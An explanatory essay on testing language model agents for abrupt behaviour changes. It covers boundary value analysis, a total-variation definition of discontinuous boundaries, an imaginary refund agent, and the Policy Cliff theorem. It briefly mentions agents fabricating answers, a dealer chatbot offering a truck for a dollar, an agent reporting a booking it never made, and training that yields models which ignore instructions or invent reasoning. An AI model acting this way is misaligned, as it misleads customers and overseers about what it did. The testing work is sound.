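# Discontinuous behaviour in language model agents and the limits of manual testing

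## Agents, tests and boundaries

A language model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do things on a user's behalf. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also take actions such as booking a seat, issuing a refund or closing an account. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so someone should test the agent before customers use it. But an agent's behaviour can change abruptly between two nearly identical requests, so a tester who tries only a request it handles correctly can miss a similar one it gets wrong.

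### One airline conversation

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, give an example from a simulated airline. A customer states her user ID and asks the agent to list her reservations and cancel one. The agent lists three and asks which one, and why. She picks reservation Z7GOZK and explains that her plans have changed. The agent looks the booking up, reports that it is eligible for cancellation and asks whether to go ahead. She answers yes, and the agent reports that the cancellation is complete. (The customer was in fact AgentEval, an automatic testing program.)

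The customer does not see many of the important steps in this exchange. A language model cannot access an airline's database directly, so it writes a tool call, a short structured command that ordinary program code carries out. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives a fuller record of a similar cancellation, in which the command `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="3RK2T9")` comes directly after the customer's "yes".

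The agent also works under a policy, meaning the conditions and procedures it must follow. *τ²-Bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark that supplies this airline, prints the policy in full. Before the agent changes the booking database it must list the details of the action and obtain an explicit yes. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must pass her to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if any one of these holds:

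- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is for business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers her reason.

The insurance covers health and weather, not a change of plans, so Z7GOZK must have qualified in some other way, but nothing in the chat shows how.

The policy then states that the cancellation tool does not check any of these conditions, so the agent has to. This is a good reason to test the whole system and not just the model. If an engineer moved the check into the tool's code, the same model with the same prompt could no longer cancel an ineligible booking, however badly it reasoned. If someone deleted a sentence from the prompt while tidying it, the same model might start cancelling tickets it should not touch. The word "agent" therefore means the model together with its prompt, tools, policy and safeguards.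 *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses the word similarly and describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and the surrounding software working together.

The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks in two scaffolds, the code that gives a model its instructions and runs its tool calls. Averaged over ten runs, the model solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, which had more features. These were coding agents, and the gap may be a different size for an airline's agent, but a tester who knew only that the model was Devstral-2 would not have known which success rate to expect.

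### What a test consists of

A test gives the agent an input and specifies in advance what counts as a correct response. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026), a second paper from the AgentEval group, includes one for the same airline. A customer with two unflown business-class flights on one reservation asks to move the first to economy and keep the second in business. The policy requires one cabin class across a reservation, so the agent passes if it tells her she cannot do this and fails if it tells her she can. The test also contains a goal, the customer's messages in order and a limit on the number of turns. A test is hand-written when a person chooses its input and expected result.

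Each test run produces a trace, which is a record of the turns in one session. An outside tester's trace contains only the messages, while the developer can usually add the tool calls and the state of the database. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another language model, reads the trace and decides whether the run passed. The judge also needs an "inconclusive" verdict for runs that never reached the point being tested. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, and a judge that sees only the messages would pass the run.

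A failure is a wrong action or reply, and a fault is its cause. If the agent had cancelled Z7GOZK before the customer said yes, that would be a failure. The fault might be an ambiguous sentence in the prompt, a tool that returned the wrong record, or a weakness in the model that no one can trace to a particular line of text.

An agent's input space is the set of all requests, conversation histories and system states that it could meet. This space is large even for a single task. For cancellations, the airline's policy distinguishes three cabin classes, three reasons, whether the customer has insurance, whether the booking was made within the last 24 hours, whether the airline has cancelled the flight, and whether the customer has begun the trip. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations, not counting different wordings of the request. The agent has only a few possible actions (cancel,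 refuse, hand over to a human), so the inputs fall into behaviour regions, which are sets of neighbouring inputs on which the agent acts in the same way. A few tests inside a region can then represent the rest of it, provided the tester knows where the region ends.

### The same request twice

A tester has to rule out chance before attributing a change in behaviour to a change in input. A language model draws each piece of its text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as searching email and scheduling meetings. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so any variation had to come from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools used in two runs had an average similarity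 of 0.87. The arguments, which are the details the agent fills in when it calls a tool, scored 0.69. The closing messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases, which is a good reason to test an agent's actions rather than its wording.

Yagubyan also found that variation in the arguments did not predict whether a task succeeded, and calls this variation benign. That is believable for a search phrase or a date format, but it would be rash to assume it at the airline, where the argument is the code of the booking the agent is about to cancel.

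A language model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites this result as a warning. The completions differed because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 completions were identical.

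Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish consistency from robustness. Consistency is how similar an agent's results are when the input stays the same, and robustness is how well it maintains its performance when the input or the conditions change. They ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on some runs.

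A discontinuous boundary is a place where a small change in input produces a large change in the *probability* of an action, and one run is not enough to estimate a probability. Suppose an agent handles a request correctly 75% of the time, and a slight rewording of it also 75% of the time. If a tester runs each once, there is a 37.5% chance (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) that one passes and the other fails, which would look like a boundary where there is none. The tester therefore has to determine how large a change counts as a boundary and how many runs are needed to establish it.

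### Boundary value analysis in ordinary software

Software testers have worked with boundaries for decades. Glenford Myers described boundary value analysis in 1979. According to *Automated black-box boundary value detection*, the method is based on the idea that developers are more likely to make mistakes where a program should switch from one behaviour to another than where its behaviour should stay the same.

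Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, work through a registration form that accepts login names of 6 to 15 characters. The possible lengths divide into three partitions, the textbook term for groups of inputs that the program should treat alike: 0 to 5 is too short, 6 to 15 is valid, 16 and above is too long. The tester takes the values at the edges and tests lengths 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16. Now suppose the programmer has written the check for "too short" with the wrong comparison:

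| Condition for "too short" | Length 4 | Length 5 | Length 6 | Length 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| length ≤ 5 (correct) | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| length < 5 | rejects | accepts (wrong) | accepts | accepts |
| length ≤ 6 | rejects | rejects | rejects (wrong) | accepts |
| length = 5 | accepts (wrong) | rejects | accepts | accepts |

A tester who tried only lengths 3 and 10 would miss the faults in the second and third rows. Lengths 5 and 6 expose both. Hamburg and Roman list ten wrong versions of the condition, and those two inputs catch eight of them. The last row shows one of the two they miss. Hamburg and Roman's remedy is a stricter variant of the technique that adds the next values out, 4 and 7. In this example, running all five of the original lengths would also catch the fault, at length 0.

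Studies disagree on whether testing at boundaries works better than picking inputs at random. Hamlet and Taylor found in 1990 that it did not, but two studies in 1997 found clear benefits. The hardest step is knowing where the boundaries are, and the tester has to do this before testing either side of them. Myers warned that it is difficult to give a cookbook for the technique, because it takes some creativity and has to be fitted to the problem.

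Some of this applies directly to agents. The airline's policy sets the current time at 15:00 on 15 May 2024. If the airline has not cancelled the flight, the agent may cancel an uninsured economy ticket bought at 15:01 on 14 May but must refuse to cancel one bought at 14:59. This is a required boundary, a division between inputs that the policy requires the agent to treat differently. The observed boundary is where the agent's behaviour actually changes. It may be at exactly 24 hours, or it may be at midnight if the model interprets "within the last 24 hours" as "today". In the second case, the agent will wrongly refuse every such customer who booked between 15:00 and midnight on 14 May.

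### What makes agents harder to test

Boundary value analysis depends on inputs having an order, as times and lengths do, so that if two values belong to one partition, everything between them does too. Requests in ordinary language have no such order. The insurance rule depends on whether the customer's reason concerns her health. "I have the flu" surely does, "I'm exhausted" might, and it is hard to tell whether "I can't face the trip" does. No request is next to "I have the flu" in the way that 6 is next to 5. Wording, tone and the facts that the customer mentions can also vary at once, and Hamburg and Roman concede that the textbook method is not readily applicable when several things vary together. Wording can also change the agent's behaviour when it should not. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five ways without altering its meaning and found that sensitivity to the rewording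 varied substantially between models, even though most of those models coped well when a tool broke down.

The right response can also depend on earlier turns and on the state of the system. In the cancellation, the customer's whole message at the decisive moment is "Yes", which authorises the agent to act only if the agent has just named the booking and asked. In a banking example from *AdaT²*, Lin and colleagues describe a customer who asks to raise the daily cash-machine limit on her card, which the policy allows once in 24 hours. Once the agent has raised the limit, the same request falls on the other side of the boundary. The tester therefore has to steer a fresh conversation to the right point for every test, which leaves more room for random variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of coding agents often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then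 follow different strategies.

Finally, the tester may not be able to inspect the agent's policy. An outside auditor, or a company that has bought its agent from a supplier, often has only the chat window. The policy may be in the prompt, the code of the tools or a knowledge base that the agent uses, and all of these can be out of reach. Testers then cannot detect faults that never appear in the agent's replies, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge of their own tool. A developer with full access can read the required boundary in the policy, but may still have to run the agent to find the observed one. The model applies the rule afresh in each conversation, so there may be no line such as `length < 6` to inspect.

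Whatever tools she uses, a tester starts by learning what the agent does and which conditions it applies, either from the policy or, if she doesn't have it, from exploratory conversations. She then writes or generates tests, including some for requests that no one had anticipated, and runs each in a fresh session. A judge gives a verdict on every trace. If the verdict is a failure, she repeats the run and checks the verdict against the policy, because the failure may be due to chance, a faulty test or a mistake by the judge. If two similar inputs lead to different actions, she tries inputs between them until she knows roughly where the behaviour changes. She keeps the informative tests and reruns them whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

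## Deciding whether a change in behaviour is a discontinuous boundary

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. The shop's policy tells it to approve eligible refunds of up to $100 and to refuse anything above that. A tester asks for $110, and the agent approves it. She asks for $174, and the agent refuses. Its behaviour changes somewhere between those amounts, and she would like to know whether this happens all at once, at some particular dollar, or whether the agent just becomes less generous as the amounts rise. If there is a sharp edge, a few more tests will find it and she can describe the problem to the shop in one sentence. If there isn't, she has to report failure rates over a whole range of amounts. (The shop and all its figures are imaginary.)

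### Why the mathematical definition does not fit text

In mathematics, a function is continuous at a point if its output can be kept as close as we like to its value there by keeping the input close enough. If the price of postage goes up for letters above 100 grams, the price is discontinuous at 100 grams, because any letter over that weight is charged the higher price, even one of 100.0001 grams.

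This definition relies on inputs that can get arbitrarily close together, but two different messages always differ by at least one character. If the tester allows only changes smaller than that, the only message she can compare with the original is the original itself, which the agent treats the same way. By the mathematical definition, then, every agent that reads text is continuous everywhere. This includes an agent that pays a refund when a customer asks for $141 but closes the customer's account when the request is for $142.

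Lipschitz continuity is a stricter condition that limits how steep a function can be. A function meets it if, for some number K, the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the conventional version does not directly apply to text. It instead uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn one text into another. But every possible agent meets this condition with K = 1, because a probability can change by at most 1 and two different messages are at least one edit apart.

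A designer can make the condition useful by forcing K to be small. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained text classifiers under a limit of this kind. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, they could prove for 38.80% of the articles that the classifier was right and would stay right after any single edit, and for 13.93% that it would stay right after any two. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which are much simpler than the models behind chatbots, and they only sorted texts into categories. The proof also depends on limiting every layer of the network, which someone testing an agent from outside cannot do.

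### Tang's "Lipschitz discontinuity"

Leonard Tang brought this mathematics into discussions of agent testing in a 2025 conference talk, transcribed in AI Engineer's *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era*. He says generative AI is hard to build with because of its "brittleness, or more technically, Lipschitz discontinuity", meaning that two requests can look alike and still get wildly different responses. He argues that an application might pass all its stored tests and fail on inputs very similar to them.

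Tang's description of the problem is helpful because it draws attention to steepness, meaning how much the behaviour changes for a given change in the request. It does not prove that any particular agent is steep. Tang neither defined nor measured a distance between inputs, and AI Engineer notes in its write-up that he uses the term to evoke a large change rather than to establish a formal property. His examples include an airline's support bot that made things up and a car dealer's chatbot that offered a pickup truck for one dollar. He did not compare either failure with a nearly identical request that went well, so the examples can't show that a small change in the request was responsible.

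Tang also has a commercial interest in the idea. According to AI Engineer's *Leonard Tang*, he is co-founder and chief executive of Haize Labs, which develops tools for testing AI systems before release. But the idea has support from people who don't sell such tools: Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were sensitive to rewordings that left the task unchanged. Tang considers randomness a minor problem because developers mostly set the temperature to zero, but a model's output can vary even at that setting. A usable definition therefore has to describe behaviour in terms of probabilities.

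### A definition that a tester can apply

Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, worked out the main part of such a definition for ordinary software. In calculus, the slope between two points is the difference in output divided by the difference in input. Programs often take and return things that have no obvious subtraction, such as databases or error messages, so Feldt and Dobslaw replaced each subtraction with a distance that the tester chooses. For a program P and two inputs a and b, this gives the program difference quotient:

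PDQ(a, b) = d_o(P(a), P(b)) / d_i(a, b)

Here d_o is the distance between the two outputs and d_i the distance between the two inputs. The program derivative at a is the same quotient with b as the nearest other input to a:

PD(a) = PDQ(a, b_min), where b_min is the input b ≠ a with the smallest d_i(a, b)

A high value means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. Feldt and Dobslaw suspect that the quotient is the more useful of the two, because a complicated input may have no well-defined nearest neighbour and the tester may care about changes in several directions. This is true of a refund request, whose nearest neighbour could be one that asks for a dollar more, drops a comma or sounds angrier.

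They tried the idea on a program that adds two numbers and should reject negative inputs and any input or sum of 6 or more. They calculated quotients across a grid of inputs and coloured the grid by their values, so that the boundaries showed up as dark lines. They then did the same for a faulty version, without needing to read either program's code. The region inside the lines was visibly larger because the faulty version accepted sums that the specification rules out.

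An ordinary program returns one output for each input, while an agent may approve a request in one run and refuse it in the next. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, offer a way around this. They were studying fairness in decisions such as university admissions, and they described a decision procedure M as something that assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. To compare two distributions P and Q, they use the total variation distance, among other measures:

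D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over every outcome a

Suppose the refund agent approves one request in 70% of runs, refuses it in 20% and hands it over to a human in 10%. For another request, the figures are 10%, 50% and 40%. The differences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2, and the distance is half of that, 0.6. The formula halves the sum because every shift from one action to another appears in it twice, as a decrease in one and an increase in the other. The distance is 0 when the agent takes each action equally often on both requests, and 1 when it never takes the same action on both.

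With distributions in place of single outputs, the steepness between two requests x and y becomes:

D_tv(M(x), M(y)) / d_i(x, y)

A discontinuous boundary requires a change in behaviour that is large as well as steep. A change of 5 percentage points over one dollar is as steep as a change of 50 points over ten dollars, but few people would call the first one large. The tester therefore needs two thresholds. *Two inputs lie on opposite sides of a discontinuous boundary if they are at most δ apart and the total variation between the agent's actions on them is at least τ.* For the refund agent, she might choose δ = $1 and τ = 0.5. Both values are judgements, and she should choose them before she sees any results, because afterwards she could easily find thresholds that make almost any pair of inputs qualify or fail.

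### How the choice of distance changes the verdict

Suppose the refund agent follows its policy perfectly and receives two pairs of requests that differ only in the amount. In each pair, it approves the smaller refund and refuses the larger, so the total variation is 1.

| Amounts | Dollars apart | Edits apart | Change per dollar | Change per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 and $101 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
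| $100 and $1000 | 900 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

The change in behaviour between $99 and $101 is 450 times as steep as the one between $100 and $1000 when distance is measured in dollars, but only a third as steep when it is measured in character edits. A tester who allowed a gap of at most $2 would count only the first pair as a boundary, while one who allowed a single edit would count only the second. Edit distance also depends on whether the customer writes the amount in digits or words. Changing "110" to "174" takes two edits, but changing "one hundred and ten" to "one hundred and seventy-four" takes ten.

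Dollars are the better choice here because the policy is about dollars. Marculescu and Feldt (2018), in *Finding a boundary between valid and invalid regions of the input space*, faced the same choice with a program that reads calendar dates. They tried Levenshtein distance, the number of days between two dates, and a compression distance, which treats two texts as close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Compression works on any kind of data, but *Automated black-box boundary value detection* warns that it may not work well for short strings, and many chat messages are short. Marculescu and Feldt expect a distance designed for a particular problem to suit that problem best, but they add that it takes effort to develop and may rest on developers' mistaken assumptions.

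Dwork and colleagues faced this problem when comparing people. Their distance is meant to measure how similar two applicants are *for the task at hand*, and they consider justifying it one of the hardest parts of their framework. They want the distance to be public so that others can dispute and refine it. A tester could do the same by stating in her report which distance she used and why.

Tang's phrase would be literally true if the tester measured distance only by the facts that the policy mentions. "Refund me $110, please" and "I'd like my $110 back" would then be at distance zero. Dwork and colleagues allow different individuals to be at distance zero, and their condition then requires identical treatment. If the agent approves one of these requests more often than the other, no value of K is large enough to satisfy the condition, because K times zero is zero. The quotient is undefined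 because its denominator is zero, but the total variation still measures how much the wording affects the agent's decisions.

The distance between outputs must be chosen just as carefully. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* mostly used the difference in the length of the printed outputs, which is very fast to compute but misses any change between outputs of equal length, such as "approved" and "declined". Comparing replies word for word flags too many changes, since Yagubyan found that the closing messages of two runs on the same task rarely matched. For an agent, comparing actions is safer than either method.

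Total variation is also a poor guide to rare actions. Suppose the agent closes the customer's account in 0.1% of runs with one wording and in 2% with another. The total variation is only 0.019, although the second wording makes closure 20 times as likely. Dwork and colleagues describe an alternative that uses the logarithm of the largest ratio between an action's two probabilities, which would reflect the increase. But this is hard to measure, because an action that occurs once in a thousand runs will usually not occur at all in twenty.

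### Required and observed boundaries

A change can satisfy the definition and still be what the shop wants. If the agent follows its policy, it approves every eligible request at $100 and none at $101, so the total variation is as large as it can be over a difference of one dollar. An agent that shifted gradually from approving to refusing between $80 and $120 would be worse, because it would refuse some customers who were entitled to a refund and pay others who weren't.

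What matters is whether the change comes in the right place. Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, distinguish the boundary that people expect from the actual one in the software, and define boundary value testing as checking that the two coincide. For agents these are the required and the observed boundary, and the inputs between them form a failure region. With amounts in whole dollars, the refund agent could behave in any of these ways:

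| Agent's behaviour | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| approves up to $100, refuses above | nowhere |
| approves up to $141, refuses above | $101 to $141, where it pays refunds it should refuse |
| approves up to $60, refuses above | $61 to $100, where it refuses refunds it should pay |
| approves every amount | everywhere above $100 |

The agent in the last row has the largest failure region and no observed boundary. Its steepness is zero everywhere, so a tester who looked only for abrupt changes would find nothing wrong with it. She also has to compare the agent's actions with the policy.

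Sometimes the required boundary needs correcting. Dobslaw and colleagues examined the date library of the programming language Julia, which gives 31 December of the year 252,522,163,911,149 as its latest possible date. When they asked for the next day, the library returned a date that looked correct but should not have existed. When they kept 31 December and raised the year, it returned a date whose day was the 28th, without an error message. They thought the mismatch might have practical reasons, such as speed, and pointed out that a discrepancy does not always mean the program is at fault, as people may need to revise what they expect of it.

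People write agents' policies in ordinary language, which often leaves it unclear where a boundary should be. A policy might not say, for example, whether a $95 jacket with $9 postage counts as a refund of $104. The tester then has no required boundary to check, and the shop has to decide what it wants. An agent can also draw a boundary that its policy never mentions. Lin and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that refuses to book a flight for a past date because such a booking makes no sense. The refusal is sensible, but the policy doesn't require it, so a tester who can't see the policy shouldn't assume that every boundary she observes is required.

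### The refund agent at $110 and $174

Suppose the tester runs each of her two requests 20 times, each time in a fresh session. The agent approves the $110 refund in 18 runs and the $174 refund in one.

She can express the uncertainty in these figures with 95% confidence intervals, which come from a procedure that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. Wilson's method, which copes well with small samples, gives these:

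| Amount | Approvals | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| $174 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |

The two intervals are far apart. The difference between the rates is 85 percentage points, with an interval of about 58 to 93. The agent approved 19 of the 40 requests, and if the amount had made no difference, at least 18 of those approvals would have fallen among the 20 runs at $110 only about once in 34 million times. The change is therefore not due to chance. If she had run all the $110 requests in the morning and all the $174 requests in the afternoon, an update that the supplier installed in between could still have caused it, so it is better to alternate the two amounts.

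She could have detected a change this large with fewer runs. Five approvals out of five at one amount and none out of five at the other would happen by chance only once in 252 times. Smaller changes take far more runs to detect. She would need nearly 60 runs at each amount to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate from 75% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

But is it a discontinuous boundary? The total variation is about 0.85, well above her threshold of 0.5, and even the lower end of the interval clears it. The two amounts are $64 apart, however, and she had decided on $1. These are two of the many patterns that would fit her results:

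| Amount | Approval rate if it declines steadily | Approval rate if it drops after $141 |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | 90% | 90% |
| $126 | 69% | 90% |
| $141 | 49% | 90% |
| $142 | 48% | 5% |
| $158 | 26% | 5% |
| $174 | 5% | 5% |

Both patterns predict the same rates at the only two amounts she has tested, so her 40 results are equally probable under either. More runs at $110 and $174 would narrow the intervals around her estimates but would not show what happens between those amounts. Her estimates imply only that the approval rate falls by an average of 1.3 points per dollar (85 points over 64 one-dollar steps), so at least one step must be at least that large. The largest step is 1.3 points if the decline is steady and 85 points if there is a single drop. The approval rate might also go up and down several times, perhaps because the agent treats round numbers like $150 differently.

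To tell these patterns apart, she has to test amounts in between, but with a suitable search she doesn't have to try every dollar. If she happened to pick $141 and $142, another 20 runs at each would probably show whether there is a drop between them. The failure region also depends on the answer. If there is a single drop there, the region runs from $101 to $141 (assuming that the agent is no stricter below $110), and the agent wrongly pays about nine in ten of those requests. If approvals decline steadily, the region has no clear upper edge, and she would have to choose a failure rate that the shop can tolerate. Even the one approval at $174 is a failure, and the shop may not want to lose money on one such request in 20.

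### Whether pass/fail scoring creates the jump

A sceptic might object that any change looks abrupt if the tester can only record a pass or a fail. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in language models, where small models scored close to zero on a task and larger models suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this objection the following year in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. In arithmetic, for example, performance seemed to leap at a certain model size when they gave credit only for a completely correct answer, but it improved smoothly when they measured how many symbols were wrong.

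A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is that probability to the fifth power:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but the whole answer is almost always wrong until that accuracy is high. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that many reported emergent abilities might be products of the analysis, not that real ones are impossible. Their argument is about models getting larger, whereas a tester keeps the agent the same and varies the request. Still, something similar can happen when a request requires several steps. If each of five steps becomes slightly less reliable as requests get longer, the success rate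 for the whole task will fall much faster than the rate for any one step.

The objection is weaker for the refund itself, because the shop pays either the full $110 or nothing. A finer measure, such as the probability that the model gives to the word "approved", might well change smoothly where the action changes abruptly. That would help in finding out why the agent behaves as it does, but it would not make the payments any more gradual.

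Dwork and colleagues note that a procedure that satisfies their Lipschitz condition still satisfies it after someone relabels its outcomes by a fixed rule. When change is measured by total variation, this means that sorting an agent's actions into fewer categories can hide a change but can't create or enlarge one. If the tester marks every run as "approved" or "not approved" by the same rule at every amount, any jump she finds was already present in the agent's actions.

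Pass/fail verdicts do not meet that condition, because the rule for passing changes at $100. The agent that approves every amount passes every test at $100 and fails every test at $101, so its pass rate falls from 100% to zero although its behaviour stays the same. The perfect agent has a pass rate of 100% on both sides, although its behaviour changes completely. The sceptic is therefore right about pass rates, and the remedy is to look for observed boundaries in the record of actions and use verdicts only to find failures.

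Majority votes can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the agent approves 11 of 20 requests at $141 and 9 of 20 at $142. A tester who records only the majority result will write "approves" for $141 and "refuses" for $142, which looks like a sharp boundary. But the estimated rates are 55% and 45%, and their intervals, 34% to 74% and 26% to 66%, overlap so much that the true rates may be the same. If the agent had instead approved 18 of 20 at $141 and 1 of 20 at $142, the majority results would be the same, but the change would meet her definition. She should therefore report the number of approvals at each amount along with any verdict.

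## Why agents change abruptly and whether failures gather there

Suppose the tester tries more amounts and finds that the refund agent approves about 90% of requests at $141 and only 5% at $142. Nobody wrote $141 into the shop's policy. Knowing how such a sharp boundary can arise would help her guess where else to look for one. She also has to decide where to run the rest of her tests. Testing around every boundary she can find makes sense if the agent's failures mostly lie close to its boundaries, but it would miss most of them if they can lie anywhere.

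### A slight preference becomes a whole action

Language models calculate with numbers that can change by tiny amounts. The model computes a score for each possible next piece of text, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If only two options matter, approving and refusing, the formula is:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Here d is the score for approving minus the score for refusing, and T is the temperature. Suppose d falls from 0.2 to −0.2 when the amount rises by a dollar:

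| Temperature | Approves when d = 0.2 | Approves when d = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 (always takes the higher score) | 100% | 0% |

The preference shifts by the same small amount in every row, but the agent has to either approve the refund or deny it. At a low temperature, it nearly always takes the action it slightly prefers. For approvals to fall from 90% to 5%, the preference d would have to drop by 5.1 at a temperature of 1, but by only 0.51 at a temperature of 0.1.

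The formula fits an agent that decides in a single word. Many agents first write out some reasoning, which involves hundreds of such choices, and an early choice can determine the later ones. If the agent happens to write that the amount is over the limit, it will probably refuse at any temperature.

This explains how an edge can be sharp, but not why it is at $141. The model's training and prompt determine where the two scores cross, and that point may not be the amount in the policy.

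### The Policy Cliff theorem

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses a similar jump in the training of language models. The last stage of training is often reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In this field, a "policy" is the model's rule for choosing actions. Xu examines how much the best possible policy changes when the reward changes slightly.

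The argument starts with the value of an action, which is the total reward the model can expect if it takes that action now and does the best it can afterwards. Rewards count for less the later they come, shrinking by a factor γ (less than 1) at each step. Xu uses a standard result about these values:

largest change in any value ≤ (largest change in any reward) / (1 − γ)

The values respond smoothly to the reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, for example, changing every reward by at most 0.01 changes every value by at most 0.1.

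The best rule, however, takes whichever action has the highest value. If one action leads all the others by a margin g, it keeps its lead as long as no reward changes by more than (1 − γ)g/2. (The factor of 2 is there because the leading action's value may fall while another's rises.) With γ = 0.9 and a lead of 0.5, rewards can change by up to 0.025 without affecting the choice. But if two actions tie for the highest value, there is no margin. Suppose a long answer and a short answer to a maths question both earn a reward of 1. Any mixture of the two is optimal. If the developer deducts 0.001 from the reward for the long answer, the only optimal rule is to give the short answer every time.

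Xu argues that ties and near-ties are common in language, because there are many valid ways to reach the same answer, and that they help explain why training sometimes produces models that ignore instructions or invent their reasoning. The jumps can also be useful, since a developer can use a small bonus to break a tie in favour of the behaviour she wants. Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, removes the jumps. It has much the same effect as raising the temperature in the table above, and the same drawback, which is that the model will sometimes take an action that isn't the best.

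The theorem is about two models trained on slightly different rewards, whereas the tester has one trained model and changes the request. It could help her understand why a new release behaves unlike the old one after a minor change in training, but it doesn't predict that either release will treat $141 and $142 differently. To extend the argument from rewards to requests, and show that a small change of request flips the choice wherever two actions nearly tie, one would have to assume some limit on how fast the values change from one request to the next. Xu assumes only that the values are continuous, and every function of text meets that condition. The theorem also describes the best possible rule, which real training may not reach.

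### Differences that build up over many steps

The refund agent makes one decision, but an agent that researches a question or reorganises a set of files may take dozens of steps, each depending on the results of the last. A small difference in the request then has more chances to change the outcome.

Rabanser and colleagues found some evidence for this by comparing two benchmarks. They had a language model reword each task the way real users type, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences, and compared the agents' accuracy on the reworded and original tasks. On 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, most of the leading models lost very little accuracy. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and code, rewording caused pronounced drops for several models. They suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few possible sequences of tool calls,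 while a reworded research question can start the agent on a different web search, and every later step builds on what it finds there.

This is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in subject, difficulty and scaffold, so the comparison can't show that the number of possible paths is responsible. The good result on the airline tasks doesn't rule out boundaries there, because the robustness score is just the accuracy on the rewordings divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that solved the first 13 tasks in their original wording and only the other 13 after rewording would get a perfect score, although its result had changed on every task.

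Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined how runs of the same task come to differ in outcome. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in real software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. The tasks take about 20 turns of tool calls on average, and 22 models attempted each one three times. Among the 2,286 combinations of model and task with all three runs, the model succeeded every time in 286, failed every time in 1,485 and had mixed results in 515. Lee compared the successful and failed runs within each mixed combination, so that differences in model or task could not explain the outcomes.

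For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number that appear in either the run or the list. If the list contains ten tools and a run uses all ten plus one other, its adherence is 10/11, or 0.91. Successful runs averaged 0.060 higher adherence than failed runs (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). The difference is consistent but small, less than the 0.09 drop from the one extra tool in this example.

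The choice of first tool did not explain the difference. When a model started with a tool it didn't usually start with, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs, as would be expected if the first tool had no effect. Lee could not distinguish the adherence of successful and failed runs a tenth, a quarter or halfway through, and the gap appeared only three-quarters of the way through. Runs may therefore diverge early, as they did in Bjarnason and colleagues' study of coding agents, without their first steps determining which of them succeed.

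Lee describes the drift as self-reinforcing, because a call to a tool outside the list raised the chance that the next call would also be outside it by 22.7 percentage points. But if only the previous call matters, this effect fades quickly, to 5.2 points on the second call after the stray one (0.227 × 0.227) and 1.2 points on the third. One stray call then leads to about 0.3 more over the rest of the run. A small difference can survive to the end of a long task only if something more lasting preserves it, such as a wrong figure that the agent has saved in a file.

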